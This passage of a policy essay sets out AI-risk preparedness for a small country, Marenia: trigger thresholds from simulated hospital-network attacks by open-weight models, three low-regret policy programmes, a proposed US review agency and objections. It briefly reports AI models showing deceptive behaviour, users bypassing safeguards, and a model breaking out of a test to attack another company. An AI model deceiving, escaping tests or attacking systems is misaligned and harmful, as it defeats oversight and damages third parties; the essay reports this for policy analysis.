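Marenia cannot delay a foreign model, so its triggers should lead to measures it can take itself. Suppose officials fear that criminals will use an open-weight model to break into hospital networks. In the July 2026 tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack only once in ten attempts, so the ministry could adopt this commitment before open models catch up with closed ones:

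*If a downloadable model completes the testing team's simulated attack in at least 8 of 40 attempts, and does so again in a second set of 40, the health service will close suppliers' remote access, install all outstanding security fixes and stop AI agents from changing records.*

| Day | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A company releases a new open-weight model, and testing begins | The head of the testing team |
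| 5 | The model succeeds in 11 of 40 attempts | The head of the testing team, who informs the minister that day |
| 8 | It succeeds in 13 of another 40 | A university team that works separately |
| 9, by noon | The minister signs the order or publishes reasons for refusing | The health minister |
| 9, after noon | If the minister has done neither, the order takes effect | The director of the health service |
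| 39 | The order expires unless the minister renews it with new evidence | The health minister |

The testers use forty attempts because ten would often mislead them. If the trigger were 3 successes in 10, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would fall short of it 38 per cent of the time. With a trigger of 8 in 40, the same model would fall short only 6 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 10 per cent would cause a false alarm 4 per cent of the time.

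If the team tested ten such weaker models a year, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring a second set of attempts would cut that chance to about 2 per cent, but the team would then miss a model with a true rate of 30 per cent about 11 per cent of the time. Marenia might prefer a single set if a false alarm would cause only minor inconvenience.

The noon deadline may matter more than the exact threshold because it stops a minister from avoiding the finding by leaving it unread, though the minister can still refuse.

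### Three programmes for keeping options open

A low-regret measure costs little and is worth taking under most views of how AI will develop. Three programmes recommend many such measures but differ on how much to spend and whether to race China.

In 2023, Karnofsky advised governments to avoid premature action, because they find it harder than companies do to drop rules and projects that no longer make sense. He suggested hiring thoughtful people, funding alignment research, learning how far other countries had got with AI, and keeping options open for monitoring and regulation.

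Winter and Bullock are just as wary of early restrictions but would spend far more. They think AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, and that building a competent government office takes years. They would therefore fund a measure that could prove useful even if there were a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money. The argument is weaker for scarce experts than for money, because if Marenia assigns all twelve of its AI officials to measures that will probably achieve nothing, nobody will be left to supervise the banks.

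The third programme came from the Institute for Progress in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they thought the government should prepare for it. They chose measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides if the risks prove unlikely. The measures also had to avoid penalising cautious developers or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

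| | Karnofsky | Winter and Bullock | Fist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for caution about rules | Governments struggle to remove them | Governments predict technology badly | Slowing AI could delay cures and economic growth |
| Spending | Mostly modest steps | Almost unlimited public money | Specific budgets, such as $84 million for CAISI |
| China | Warns against too much focus on competition | Protect American models from theft | Widen the American lead, but also negotiate |
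| Stronger action later | Leaves the choice open | Conditional rules, but no wider emergency powers | Thresholds that would shift effort from risky research to safety and useful products |

All three want governments to employ more experts, learn more about advanced AI and protect it from theft. They differ most over competition. Karnofsky feared that governments would hurry to build powerful AI before their rivals. Seven of the 23 recommendations are meant to extend the American lead, partly through tighter export controls and more electricity and data centres. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer lead would give the United States time to manage the risks. That is true only if developers use the time for safety, because otherwise more computing power brings dangerous models sooner.

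Those seven measures are also hard to call low-regret outside the United States, since tighter controls could cut a middle power off from chips. For such a country, the most useful recommendation is the last, that governments with evaluation institutes work together on risk guidelines and on ways to verify how others use their chips. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on such verification, so a small country could make a noticeable contribution.

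*AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, tests twenty options for European governments against five possible futures. One long-term idea from its publisher, the Centre for Future Generations, is to prepare tax systems for a time when AI replaces workers. A finance ministry can start on that without any influence over developers.

### A review agency with limited powers

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency, with CAISI as its technical core. His proposed law would set up an office that can check claims about a model and give the government a narrow power to act on the findings. Without that power, officials would be left using laws meant for other purposes, as they were with export controls in June 2026.

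The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before its release. For an urgent threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to issue a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse, and it could not keep all its findings classified. Its remedies would depend on what it found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | Fix the flaw and monitor use |
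| Moderate help with misuse | Release with conditions, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Restrict access temporarily until the developer reduces the risk |
| An acute threat to national security | Issue an emergency order and hold a classified review |

If Anthropic's account of the flaw in Fable was right, the first remedy would have been enough. Reviewers would have tested that account instead of relying on Anthropic or Amazon, and hospitals abroad might have kept their access.

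Seventy-two hours may be enough to examine a frontier model, because the agency would only check a specific claim against tests it had already run. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five companies, but it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The method would work badly for a model the agency had never seen, and no order could recall an open-weight model.

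Critics expect the industry to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is easier to capture, because the June shutdown began when Amazon's chief executive contacted a cabinet member. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it from the federal budget instead of company fees, and make Congress renew it periodically. Some companies also want a stronger evaluator. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* supports making CAISI the main federal body for frontier safety, though OpenAI might withdraw that support after the agency's first order against it.

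The compulsory review would go beyond most of the preparatory measures. Rasser thinks it would add little delay because developers already spend weeks testing a model before release. He may be right about the large companies, but a smaller one might have to wait. Congress could reduce the burden by creating the agency and its emergency power first and adding compulsory reviews once the agency had enough staff to finish them on time.

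Allied governments could recognise each other's security evaluations. A middle power would then learn more about the American models it uses, although only the US government could order changes to them.

### Objections to preparing

#### Preparation can replace action

A government can hire staff and commission plans for years without restricting anything. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if-then commitments written in 2020 would have included deceptive behaviour by AI as a trigger. Models have since shown such behaviour, or come close to it, and development has continued. This is weak evidence, because the triggers could be chosen with knowledge of what models had done. But it is easy to believe that people grow used to warning signs.

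Winter and Bullock reply that supporters of stricter laws can back preparation while they campaign for those laws. That works only if legislators do not treat preparation as a substitute for them. Marenia's parliament could set a date for its first vote on stronger measures and require the testing team to publish its evidence a month before.

#### Triggers can fail

Anthropic was the first company to publish an if-then policy, in 2023, and 11 others have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The policy led the company to build better filters against weapons advice, which it switched on in May 2025.

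But the thresholds were much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials end. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and replaced some firm promises with public goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has largely given up hard commitments, though he credits it for saying so openly.

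A government trigger could fail in the same way, so officials should decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Marenia could require more tests within a week and temporarily ban new remote connections after a result between 5 and 7 successes. A company can rewrite its own policy when a threshold becomes inconvenient, but a threshold in statute is harder to change because a minister has to persuade parliament.

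#### Governments can abuse emergency powers

EFF, an American civil liberties group, argues that the Trump administration has repeatedly singled out Anthropic for arbitrary punishment after the company refused its demands on weapons and surveillance. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because of the danger that governments could abuse them in this way. But they point out that a government facing a real emergency might need to do what the Pentagon did or threatened to do, such as removing a company from military supply chains.

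Rasser proposes narrower powers with stricter limits. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the United States already has broad powers but no clear standard for using them, which is Rozenshtein's main complaint. A law creating the agency would help only if Congress also stopped officials from using export controls for the same purpose. Otherwise, they could avoid the agency whenever its evidence did not suit them.

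Marenia, by contrast, has no such powers to replace, so any new power adds some risk of abuse. Parliament should limit it to suspending models in public services, so that a minister could not use it to close a critical newspaper's website on the grounds that the site uses AI.

#### Existing law may be enough

Supporters of a market-led approach think governments should enforce existing laws and let companies fix their own products. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like all software, has flaws that need fixing, and that such a flaw is not a national security crisis. This argument is persuasive for a narrow flaw that a developer can correct in a few days, but less so for a model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company.

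Existing law does cover some of that behaviour. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without waiting for a new statute. But a lawsuit works only if the victim notices the attack and can identify who caused it. Winter and Bullock add that almost nobody would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and that advanced AI may have comparable military uses. The comparison holds only if AI becomes that dangerous, which many sceptics doubt. A sceptic could still accept a register of large computing sites, which would require little more of Marenia than a form and an official's time to read it.
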